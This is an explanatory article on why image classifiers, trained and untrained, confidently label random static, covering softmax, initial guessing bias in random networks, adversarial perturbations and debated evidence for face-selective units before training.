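# Do neural networks find meaningful categories in noise? Untrained networks, fooling images and the horse in the static

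## How a classifier labels any picture, and what a meaningful label would be

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute scores from pixel values through long chains of multiplication and addition, using many adjustable numbers called weights. They do well on photographs like those they were trained on. They also return a label for any other picture of the right size, including static, which is made by drawing each pixel independently at random and looks like the screen of an untuned television.

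Suppose a network labels a square of static "horse" with 99% confidence, but nobody who looks at it sees a horse. What, if anything, does the label pick out? Perhaps it picks out nothing, and the network produced "horse" only because it had to produce some label. Perhaps the static contains a pattern that the network responds to but that people cannot see or have no use for. Or perhaps training gave the network a rough copy of the human category, which works for photographs but also includes images it shouldn't. The question is even more puzzling for untrained networks, which also sort pictures into classes without having learned from any pictures of horses.

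### From pixels to a confidence

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in all. Lecture slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, write a classifier as a function f(x, W) that takes the 3,072 numbers x and the weights W and returns ten class scores. There is one score for each label in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs whose labels include horse, frog and truck. In the simplest version, each label has its own 3,072 weights, and its score is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight.

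Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the share of label i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Take three labels, horse, frog and truck, with scores of 8, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 2.7, so horse gets 0.992 of the total, frog 0.007 and truck 0.001. The classifier's label is "horse" and its confidence, the share of the top label, is 99.2%.

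If a second picture's three scores are each 108 lower, at −100, −105 and −107, softmax returns exactly the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. If a score is treated as the amount of evidence for a label, the second picture offers almost no evidence for any of them, yet the confidence is as high as before. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) conclude in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that softmax confidence ranks the available labels against one another but does not show whether any of them fits.

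The percentage also depends on a constant that engineers can change, so "99% horse" doesn't measure horse-likeness on a fixed scale. Engineers often divide all the scores by this constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes this as a way to make the classifier's confidence match how often it is right. With a temperature of 5, the horse in the example drops from 99% to 62% but still comes first.

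### Why some label always wins

The shares add up to one, so the top label of a ten-label classifier always has at least a tenth. If the list has no entry for "none of these", the classifier picks one of the listed labels whatever the picture shows. Valdenegro-Toro calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed.

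That explains why the classifier gives static a label, but not why it does so with 99% confidence. A classifier with ten labels could instead give each one a probability of a tenth. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a nearly even spread like this as the desired output for a degenerate picture.

Classifiers do otherwise partly because of their training targets. The target for a horse photograph is usually 1 for horse and 0 for everything else. Softmax never quite reaches 1 with finite scores, so training can always improve the fit by pushing the horse score further above the rest. Valdenegro-Toro lists these all-or-nothing targets among the causes of overconfidence and describes a softer substitute, which takes a small part of the target, typically a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With three labels, the target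 becomes about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03. Both kinds of target apply to photographs, so neither limits how large the gap between scores can be for static.

The obvious fix is to add an option for pictures that belong to no known class. Goodfellow and colleagues describe an extra "rubbish" output as the traditional remedy, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) cites OpenMax, an added layer that estimates how likely it is that a picture belongs to no known class. A simpler method rejects any picture whose confidence falls below a threshold. But there is no limit to the kinds of picture missing from a classifier's training, and some of them receive high confidence. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and then tested them on 50 other types. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that received at least 90% confidence, a threshold method accepted 48% as familiar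 when an older network supplied the visual features, and 87% when a much stronger network did. Yet the stronger network had raised accuracy on the familiar aircraft from 10% to about 50%. Unfamiliar aircraft resemble familiar ones, so this result is little direct evidence about static, but it is evidence against the idea that better features alone will teach a classifier when to abstain.

### Random weights, and what training changes

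Before training, a neural network's weights are random numbers. Neylon (2022), in *A Visual Exploration of Random Neural Networks*, shows how such a network works layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The results become the next layer's inputs.

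The weights are random, but their typical size is chosen to keep the signal from growing or shrinking as it passes through the layers. If we ignore the constants and the bending, a layer with n inputs and n outputs, whose weights have mean zero and standard deviation σ, multiplies the squared length of its input by nσ² on average. If that factor were 2, ten layers would increase the squared length about a thousandfold, and if it were a half, they would shrink it to about a thousandth. Setting σ to 1/√n makes the factor 1. For a layer that takes in 3,072 pixel values, σ is then about 0.018. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) analyses networks set up on the same principle. Their weights are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance that shrinks as the layer grows, and all added constants are set to zero.

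An untrained network, like a trained one, assigns a picture to the class with the largest output. It can therefore sort pictures, but its outputs have no connection to their names. Someone could swap "horse" and "frog" on the list of names without changing anything about the network.

Training connects pictures to labels. For each labelled photograph in turn, the procedure calculates which small change to each weight would raise the share the network gives to that label, then makes the change. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network returns ten scores for any set of 3,072 numbers.

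A list of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. If every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the space is a cube, and every possible 32 by 32 picture is a point in it. With the usual 256 brightness levels, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. A classifier divides the entire cube, except for the borders, into ten labelled regions, but training has constrained those borders only near the photographs. A point chosen at random from the cube is virtually certain to be static, and the classifier gives it the label of whichever region it falls in.

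Valdenegro-Toro says a network interpolates on pictures near its training pictures and extrapolates on pictures far from them, and describes extrapolation as "basically guessing". That is fair as a judgement of the labels' accuracy, but the borders between labels far from the training pictures may still follow a pattern.

### Static, fooling images and perturbations

Studies in this area use several kinds of odd picture, which support different conclusions. With ordinary static, nobody has picked the picture for its label. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave 1,000 such pictures to a network trained on CIFAR-10, about half of the confident labels were "frog" and none were "horse". Someone who wants static that this network confidently labels "horse" therefore has to search for it.

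Such a search can produce a fooling image, a picture in which people recognise nothing but which a classifier labels with high confidence. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which describes a search that found static a network labelled "lion" with near certainty. Not all fooling images look like static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) gives the example of a set of slanted lines labelled "baseball". Those that do look like static differ from real noise because their pixels are not independent, since the search adjusted them together to raise the score. A fooling image proves that a picture with that label exists and that a search can find it, but doesn't show how common such pictures are.

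An adversarial perturbation starts from an ordinary picture that the network labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it as an added pattern that makes the top label differ from the correct one while staying within a size limit. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, which means no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. For example, a person still sees a daisy, but the network now labels it "jaguar" (a pair from Zhou and Firestone). The term "adversarial" is used loosely, and *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) acknowledges that it has no precise definition. The daisy picture still has a correct label, which the network has missed, whereas static has no correct label on the network's list.

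A robust network is trained to keep its label when a picture changes slightly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Robust networks tend to be less confident than standard ones, so a confidence of 90% in "horse", which is routine for a standard network, is unusual for them. Salvatore and colleagues put confidence at 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 photographs that robust networks get right, where standard networks often reach 95% or more.

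### Three tests for a category

Whether the label "horse" means anything when a classifier assigns it to static depends on what a label must do to count as meaningful. The tests below are a provisional way to organize the cases that follow. They are not an established standard, though two of them adapt criteria from philosophy.

A label passes the information test if someone who knew only the label could infer something about what is in the picture. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples of carrying information: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees carries none, and neither does a network that labels every picture "frog". To apply the test to static, one would collect many squares labelled "horse" and many labelled "frog", then check whether the two groups differ in something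 measurable without running the network again. Without that last condition the test would be trivial, since a label always reveals which of the network's regions the picture fell into. Even with it, the test is easy to pass, since a rule that sorted pictures by the brightness of one corner pixel would do so.

The sharing test is whether other networks, or people, would sort the same pictures in the same way. For example, two strangers told to sort buttons by colour will make nearly the same piles. Networks might agree with one another on a sorting that no person would reproduce, so the result can depend on whether the test uses networks or people.

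The label on this picture passes the error test if there is a standard by which it could be wrong. Blank envelopes dealt into pigeonholes at random can't be in the wrong place, because they have no addresses to check against. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that the standard comes from a task, so an internal state can misrepresent only relative to something the system is meant to do, such as identifying other people. The people who labelled a trained classifier's photographs gave it a task, but it is hard to see what an untrained classifier's task could be.

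The information and error tests come from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which asks when a pattern of activity inside a language-processing network represents a property, such as a word being a noun. Harding's criteria are that the pattern carries information about the property, that the network uses this information for its task, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Philosophers disagree about the third criterion, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. To apply the criteria to a classifier's final label instead of its inner activity, this section drops the requirement of use, because no later part of the network uses the label, and adds the sharing test.

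A category that passes the information and error tests but fails the sharing test with people is meaningful but unhelpful to us. A man who shelves his books by the town where he bought them has categories of this kind. Each shelf carries information, and he can misplace a book, but no visitor would arrive at the same arrangement or find anything in it. A category that fails the information test has no meaning, whatever it is called. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) similarly distinguishes a network state that fails to represent anything from one whose content people cannot grasp.

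Räz also explains why the difference is hard to establish from examples. The same examples can fit more than one concept. For example, a set of image regions that all contain aeroplanes would equally suit "tube with wings". The category "horse" may also carry plenty of information across photographs and none across static, so each test needs a stated set of pictures, and a good score on photographs doesn't show that the category is meaningful in noise.

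## What an untrained network does with noise

An untrained classifier makes a good first case because no photograph has shaped how it sorts images. Many designs divide static unevenly among their labels, even though their weights are random and nobody has set them to favour any label. Francazi and colleagues found that common networks put most pictures, and sometimes all of them, into a single class before training begins. They named this tendency initial guessing bias.

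Their simplest example uses the dog and cat photographs from CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the picture. They built two versions. One uses ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. The other uses tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, and average pooling. They started each version many times with fresh random weights and recorded what share of the photographs it labelled "dog". The share was most often about 50% with tanh and average pooling, and most often 0% or 100% with ReLU and max pooling.

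### Why one class takes nearly everything

Dogs and cats might differ in some way that random weights happen to pick up. The theory rules this out by using noise instead of photographs. Every input is a list of numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero, so the inputs contain no real classes.

Take one fixed set of random weights, feed in many noise pictures, and record the "dog" score each time. If the layers are very wide, the scores form a bell curve. The "cat" scores form another bell curve of the same width, but with a different centre, because the random weights fix a separate centre for each class. If the two centres nearly coincide, each class wins about half the time. If the dog centre lies two standard deviations above the cat centre, "dog" wins about 92% of the time, and with a larger gap it wins practically always. Francazi and colleagues measure the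 bias with a ratio:

γ = (variance of the centres across random starts) / (variance of a score across pictures)

A γ of zero means an even split. As γ grows without limit, every start puts all the pictures into one class.

The centres differ because ReLU never returns a negative number, so each value in the layer before the scores has a positive average across pictures. Each class's score is a weighted sum of those values, and its centre is the same weighted sum of their averages. Since each class has its own random weights, each gets its own centre. With tanh and inputs centred on zero, positive and negative values cancel, the averages are zero, and the centres coincide. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, Francazi and colleagues proved that the bias appears exactly when these averages are not zero. Subtracting a suitable constant from the output of ReLU removes the bias.

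Max pooling strengthens the effect because the largest of several values has a higher average and varies less than a single value. In a network with one ReLU layer and no pooling, an even split is the most common result, although lopsided splits are also common. With max pooling, the two extremes are the most common results.

Preprocessing matters for a similar reason. Engineers usually shift pixel values to average zero. If they leave the values between 0 and 1, all pictures share a large common component, which gives even a tanh network a bias. Extra layers amplify an existing bias but can't create one.

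Many modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network to a standard spread and often a standard average. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, worked out how these layers change the bias. A normalisation layer after ReLU removes the positive average that ReLU creates, so the splits are close to even. If the layer comes before ReLU, the positive average returns. In that case, batch normalisation, which standardises each hidden value across many pictures, holds the bias at a moderate level at any depth. Layer normalisation, which standardises all the hidden values for one picture, lets the bias grow with depth. Standard ResNets normalise before ReLU, so the bias also occurs in a widely used family of image networks.

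In the same work, the splits on CIFAR-10 photographs closely matched those on noise, which suggests that the network's design mattered more than the content of the pictures. Handwritten digits fitted the noise theory less well, probably because many of their pixels hardly change from one picture to the next.

With more labels, an untrained network can assign no pictures to some of them. When Francazi and colleagues passed 10,000 pictures through an untrained ReLU network with max pooling and 100 labels, the most common number of pictures per label was zero.

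A network can put every picture in the same class without being confident about any of them. If ten scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 1, softmax gives the top label a probability of roughly 30%. An untrained network with scores like these might label every square of static "frog", with about 30% confidence each time. The 99% in the running example requires much larger gaps between scores.

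### How similarity grows from layer to layer

A second description of the bias allows a calculation by hand. It treats each picture as a vector of pixel values and uses r, the cosine of the angle between two pictures. To find r, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 for identical pictures, −1 for a picture and its exact negative, and close to 0 for two unrelated pictures of centred noise. With 3,072 values per picture, r for such noise typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02.

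A wide layer of random weights followed by ReLU changes r according to a fixed rule:

f(r) = (√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)) / π

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) credits the derivation to Cho and Saul. For unrelated pictures, r = 0, the second term vanishes, and f(0) = 1/π, or about 0.32. The first layer therefore makes unrelated pictures somewhat similar, because ReLU outputs are never negative. About a quarter of the hidden values are positive for both pictures, so multiplying the two pictures' values gives a positive product. The other products are zero, so there are no negative products to cancel the positive ones.

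Applying the rule again gives the similarity after the next layer. A random two-way readout then computes one more random weighted sum and assigns the label by its sign. It gives the two pictures different labels with probability arccos(r)/π. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) gives a short proof. For each picture, half of all directions for the readout weights give a positive sum. In the plane that contains both pictures, these directions form two half-circles, which overlap more when the pictures point in more similar directions.

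The table covers two pairs of noise pictures. One pair has pixel values centred on zero, and the other has raw values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

| Wide ReLU layers | Similarity, centred noise | Chance of different labels | Similarity, raw pixels | Chance of different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 40% | 0.79 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 34% | 0.82 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 29% | 0.84 | 18% |
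| 4 | 0.68 | 26% | 0.86 | 17% |

The two raw noise pictures start with a cosine similarity of 0.75 because their pixel values are all positive. The average product of two independent pixels is ½ × ½ = ¼, the average square of one pixel is ⅓, and ¼ divided by ⅓ is 0.75. Raw noise pictures resemble one another because they are all mid-grey on average, though a person would probably not count that as a resemblance.

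This calculation and the theory of bell curves describe the same thing. The similarity r in the last hidden layer is the part of a score's average square that all noise pictures share, and 1 − r is the part that varies between them, so γ = r/(1 − r). After one layer γ is about 0.5, and after four it is about 2.1. These values imply that about 6% of random starts with one layer, and 38% with four, put more than 90% of centred noise into one of two classes. With raw pixels instead of centred ones, the four-layer figure is 61%.

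According to *Rapid training*, a much deeper network, with 100 layers, raises the similarity between any two pictures to at least 0.996, even for a picture and its exact negative. A random readout then separates the two pictures less than 3% of the time.

The formula assumes fully connected layers of unlimited width, but it holds up reasonably well without those assumptions. *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) uses the same map for convolutional layers. In real networks, which have finite width, the scores deviate from a bell curve. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) simulated ReLU networks with 64 units per layer and found that units in the same layer depend on one another, whereas the infinite-width theory treats them as independent. The percentages for four layers are therefore good approximations for wide networks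 and rougher ones for narrow networks.

### Why the names are interchangeable

A randomly initialized network may give nearly every input the same label, and chance determines which one. The final layer has one set of weights for "horse" and another for "ship", both drawn at random from the same distribution. Swapping the two sets gives another untrained network, exactly as likely as the first, that outputs "ship" wherever the first outputs "horse".

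It follows that, across all random starts, any given picture is as likely to get "horse" as "ship". With ten labels, each has a 10% chance, whether the picture is static, a blank square or a photograph of a horse. Francazi and colleagues make the same point about the share of pictures each class receives. Averaged over random starts, the shares are equal, but in a network with the bias, a single start can be very far from that average, however large the network or the collection of pictures. Averaging over starts therefore hides the bias, so the theory has to describe one fixed set of weights applied to many pictures.

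An untrained network's class names are arbitrary, but the way it groups photographs is not entirely so. Two nearly identical pictures, with a similarity of 0.99, get different labels in fewer than 5% of random two-way networks, so most untrained networks keep them together, whatever the class is called. But independent squares of centred static all have nearly the same similarity to one another, close to zero. In wide, fully connected networks, no pair is noticeably more likely than any other to land in the same class, and the groups change with each new random start.

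### Random weights give simple rules

Networks with random weights compute much smoother functions than they would if each picture's label were decided by a coin toss. With coin tosses, changing one pixel would mean a new toss, so you couldn't use one picture's label to predict the labels of similar pictures.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured how smooth these functions are. They gave networks random weights, fed them every point of a regular grid, and treated the outputs as the brightness values of an image. They measured the image's fine detail by the frequencies of the waves that compose it, the order of the polynomials that fit it, and how much a standard compression method could shrink it. The three measures agreed closely. Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Such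 networks can compute complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which are very unlikely to be drawn at random.

Not all neural networks show this simplicity. With tanh or sine functions instead of ReLU, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Neylon's pictures of deep tanh networks also become more intricate with each added layer. Teney and colleagues also built an unusual network with no preference for low or high frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise, and training it produced nothing of practical use.

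De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a related result for networks that assign one of two labels. The inputs are strings of n values, each −1 or 1, like black-and-white static. In a wide random ReLU network, the nearest string with the other label differs on average in at least √(n/(2π ln n)) places. The number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For 3,072 values, that means at least about 8 well-chosen flips or about 1,000 random ones. If a separate coin toss decided each string's label, the figures would be 1 and 2.

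A rule that is simple to state can still be unlikely, however. De Palma and colleagues give the example of parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Flipping any one bit reverses the answer, so a random network has almost no chance of computing parity. Random networks compute rules whose answers stay the same after many random flips.

For ReLU networks one can be more specific about what the rule looks like. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) expands the similarity map as a series:

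f(r) = 1/π + r/2 + r²/(2π) + …

For high-dimensional noise, each term gives the share of the score's average square that comes from one kind of dependence on the pixels. In a network with one hidden layer, about 32% comes from a constant that is the same for every picture and causes the guessing bias, 50% from a weighted sum of pixel values, and 18% from anything more complicated. With four layers, the shares are about 68%, 14% and 18%. A shallow random network therefore mostly compares the static with one random template of light and dark and adds a fixed amount, which dominates the score in a deeper network.

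### Small changes that flip the label

It takes 8 chosen flips or 1,000 random ones to change the output of these rules, so the output is much easier to change on purpose than by accident. Several groups have proved that untrained networks, like trained ones, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x with d values, a change of length about ‖x‖/√d reverses the label, ignoring slowly growing factors, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. For a picture with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, so the change is about 2% as long as the picture. Gradient descent finds this change by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that moves the score fastest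 towards the other label.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough to push the score of an untrained two-layer network past zero. If the picture is scaled to have length √d, then with high probability the score is at most about 1 in size, and a step of length at most about 1 along the gradient is enough to change it by 1. The gradient, which lists how fast the score responds to each pixel, hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. Within that range the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, so a step of length around 1 carries the score past zero. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also showed that a single direction, which depends only on the weights, can replace the gradient for different inputs.

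A weighted sum also explains why chosen changes affect the score more than random ones. Suppose all 3,072 pixels change by the same tiny amount, and each change moves the score up or down by one unit. If every change moves the score the same way, the total is 3,072 units. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 55 units. Random noise therefore has to be about 55 times stronger to have the same effect.

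In raw static with values from 0 to 1, the pixel values have a typical size of about 0.58. Dividing by 55 gives 0.01, or between two and three of the 255 brightness steps. This is only a rough scale because the theorems don't specify the constants, but it is well below the usual limit of 8 steps for attacks on trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Later work removed many of the restrictions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers functions other than ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) showed that convolutional networks have such perturbations too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks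 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the required change to about ‖x‖/√d, again with a single gradient step. Their proof requires a fixed depth and covers smooth relatives of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

The growth of similarity leads to an exception. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a sufficiently deep random ReLU network can return nearly the same score for every input. A small change then cannot flip the label, because nearly every input gets the same one. Such a network is very stable only because its output barely depends on the picture.

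These networks are sensitive to small changes even though they have learned nothing, so the same sensitivity in a trained network doesn't by itself show that it has discovered subtle patterns. High dimension and a nearly linear response are enough to produce it. It is less clear whether the same mechanism explains trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones and could usually flip the label with a change a few units long, compared with a length of 28 for the picture itself. This fits the theory for random weights, but Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour.

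### What "horse" means before training

The result of the information test depends on the network's random starting weights. If a network with two classes splits static evenly between them, its label halves the possibilities and so carries one bit of information about the picture. If it puts 99% of the static in one class, the average falls to 0.08 bits. If it puts everything in one class, the label carries no information because it is the same for every picture.

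Even the full bit is very little information about what is in the picture. In the simplest case, the label depends on a random weighted sum of 3,072 centred pixels. The average brightness of each pixel will then differ by about 3% of its standard deviation between squares labelled "horse" and squares labelled "ship", in a pattern that matches the random weights. With enough squares, someone could measure this difference, so the label passes the test, but no more impressively than the corner-pixel rule.

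An untrained network fails the sharing test on static. Two independent networks that each split centred noise evenly into two classes will agree on about half the squares, as two coin flips would, and swapping the class names in one network doesn't help. Two strongly biased networks may agree on every square, but only because each has put all the squares in one class. People would have no reason to reproduce either sorting. Untrained networks do better on photographs, because most random starts keep near-duplicates together, and some untrained networks contain structure that is useful for recognising real objects.

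An untrained network's clearest failure is on the error test. Researchers can check its outputs against the names on dog and cat photographs. If it labels 60% of them correctly, exchanging its two outputs gives an equally likely network that labels 40% correctly, so the average over random starts is exactly 50%. The people who labelled the photographs set that standard, and nothing has yet connected the network's outputs to it. Static doesn't have even that standard, so an untrained network that calls a square of static "horse" has not mistaken it for a horse.

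## Face-selective units and readable features in untrained networks

An untrained network's class names are arbitrary, but they apply only to its last layer. The earlier layers contain thousands of units, each of which outputs a number for every picture. Some of these units might respond to a recognisable kind of object without any training. The best-known evidence for such units involves faces.

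Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave random weights to AlexNet, a convolutional network, and removed the layers that produce labels. The last remaining layer applies 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions. They counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264. They showed the network grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, along with faces cut into patches and rearranged. The classes were closely matched in brightness, contrast, size and position.

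A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to 200 faces than to pictures of any other class, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Across 100 random initializations, an average of 250 units qualified, or about 0.6% of the layer. If no unit's response depended on the class of the picture, at most about 22 would have passed by luck, so this kind of luck can't explain the result. The first two layers had hardly any face-selective units.

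Besides luck, a unit could pass because it is slightly sensitive to one of the many ways faces differ from chairs and flowers. With 200 pictures per class, even a slight sensitivity would be enough. Baek and colleagues ruled out some of these differences as explanations. The units responded no more strongly to rearranged faces, or to pictures that kept the texture of a face without its layout, than to non-faces. They also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones.

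They then asked what kind of picture each unit responds to most. They showed the network 2,500 pictures of light and dark blobs at random positions, added the pictures together, weighting each by the unit's response, and repeated the process 100 times, each time starting from the previous sum. For face-selective units the result looked like a crude face, the closest this work comes to a horse in static. A second method also produced face-like pictures, but it used an image generator trained on photographs, which may account for some of the likeness.

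As well as faces, Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found selective units for 39 of them, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose pictures produced similar responses in the layer tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59). They concluded that random weights tend to produce units selective for objects with a simple layout, such as faces. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes a similar search with nine kinds of object, such as monitors, beds and chairs, in pictures matched for brightness and contrast.

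### Testing the units on new pictures

Three later groups looked for such units and then tested them on pictures from a different source. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) examined a later layer of AlexNet. In the untrained version, 14.6% of the units favoured faces, bodies, scenes or written words, compared with 35.7% after training, and the untrained units' preferences were about half as strong. On a second set of 400 colour pictures, only the trained network's units kept their preferences.

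Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested 20 untrained networks of four designs. Their criterion for selectivity required a much larger difference than Baek and colleagues' had, and none of the 20 networks met it across faces, bodies and scenes. Some units counted as selective under a looser threshold, but their selectivity did not consistently carry over to new pictures. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, similarly found candidate units for faces and scenes in an untrained ResNet-50, but these units lost their selectivity on two other sets of pictures.

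Baek and colleagues had also tested their units on four new sets of faces, including photographs from another collection and computer-generated heads, and the units still preferred faces. The conflict with the later results may arise because the later groups replaced both the faces and the non-faces, whereas Baek and colleagues describe only new faces. A unit that responds to a pale oval with dark patches in its upper half, for example, will respond more strongly to almost any set of faces than to a fixed set of chairs and horns. That preference may disappear when the comparison pictures include other pale ovals, or when the background changes from grey texture to plain white. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

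The three replies are also not fully independent, because all of them tested on the colour pictures from Prince and colleagues. Janini and Cichy added a second test set, so their result is the hardest to attribute to one unusual collection. On balance, the evidence favours the critics. Untrained networks contain units that separate one set of face pictures from one set of other pictures, but these units do not reliably separate faces from everything else.

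Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that the label "face-selective" is loose. It covers units that respond only to faces and units that respond to everything but slightly more to faces. Because they share a name, readers easily assume that both do what face-selective regions of the brain do.

### Does a random network contain a dog detector?

The argument over faces resembles one about the "lottery ticket" idea that a large random network already contains small networks that work. Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deleted some of a random network's connections, left the remaining weights unchanged, and got a network that could do a task. One reading is that the useful network was there from the start and the researchers only uncovered it. By the same reasoning, an untrained network might contain a dog detector.

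Sceptics answer that deleting connections is a form of training. If every pair of units in a network were joined by many connections, with positive and negative weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, an engineer could give each pair almost any total weight by choosing which connections to delete. The engineer could therefore build any circuit with that number of units. A dog detector made this way would come from the engineer's choices. It would be odd to say that the original network contained it, because in the same sense the network contained a detector for everything.

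A defender can reply that this standard is too strict. Each connection takes part in many overlapping circuits, and some of those circuits may already be slightly better than chance at picking out dogs. Training would then strengthen the connections that help more than they hurt. On this view, training builds on these weak circuits, even though no unit reliably detects dogs beforehand.

How much the choice contributes depends on how many options there were. Deleting connections in a network with a million weights involves a million yes-or-no decisions. Picking one unit out of 43,264 is equivalent to only about 15 such decisions, since 2 to the power 15 is 32,768. Suppose every unit sorted pictures into dogs and other things at random, with equal odds. With 15 pictures, we would expect about one of the 43,264 units to sort them all correctly. With 400 pictures, the best unit would get about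 60% right, but it would get only about 50% right on new pictures.

Choosing a unit after seeing its responses can make a useless unit look like a good face detector on a small set of pictures, and a moderately good one on a larger set. Success on new pictures rules out that explanation, provided that they differ from the old ones in the ways that matter. It would then show that the network contains a unit whose response correlates with faces, but not that the network uses the unit to detect faces, because the next layer combines its output with thousands of others using random weights. The unit therefore fails Harding's criterion of use.

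### What a simple readout can recover

Even if no single unit detects faces, the layer as a whole may contain enough information to tell faces from other things. Baek and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the network's responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures, then trying it on new pictures. The classifier did nearly as well with 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units. It could also detect faces using units that favoured hands, horns, flowers or chairs, so the information was not confined to the face-selective units.

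A classifier that uses a weighted sum of 43,264 responses can almost always fit 80 pictures perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its performance on the new pictures shows that the responses are informative.

In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), Amid, Anil and colleagues studied the same idea without singling out any units. They gave each network one output instead of ten and initialized it many times with new random weights. Each set of weights turned a picture into one number, so 3,072 sets produced a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has pixel values. They then trained a linear classifier, or readout, on these lists while keeping the random weights fixed.

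The readout works because the lists preserve similarity. Amid and colleagues define the similarity of two pictures x and y as

k(x, y) = average over random weights θ of f(x; θ) × f(y; θ)

where f(x; θ) is the network's single output for picture x when its weights are θ. Two pictures have a high similarity if random networks tend to give them outputs of the same sign and a large size. A finite number of starts gives an estimate of this average, which improves as the number grows.

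In the simplest case, f is a random weighted sum of the pixels, and the average is proportional to the dot product of the two pictures. For two pictures scaled to length 1, an estimate from 3,072 random sums is typically off by about 0.02. The random weights therefore mix the pixels but almost preserve the distances between pictures. Two horse photographs that were close together stay close together, so a readout that gives one a high score will tend to give the other a high score too.

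ReLU changes the similarities, but in a wide, fully connected network it preserves their order. For example, one layer raises a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.61 and one of 0.9 to about 0.91.

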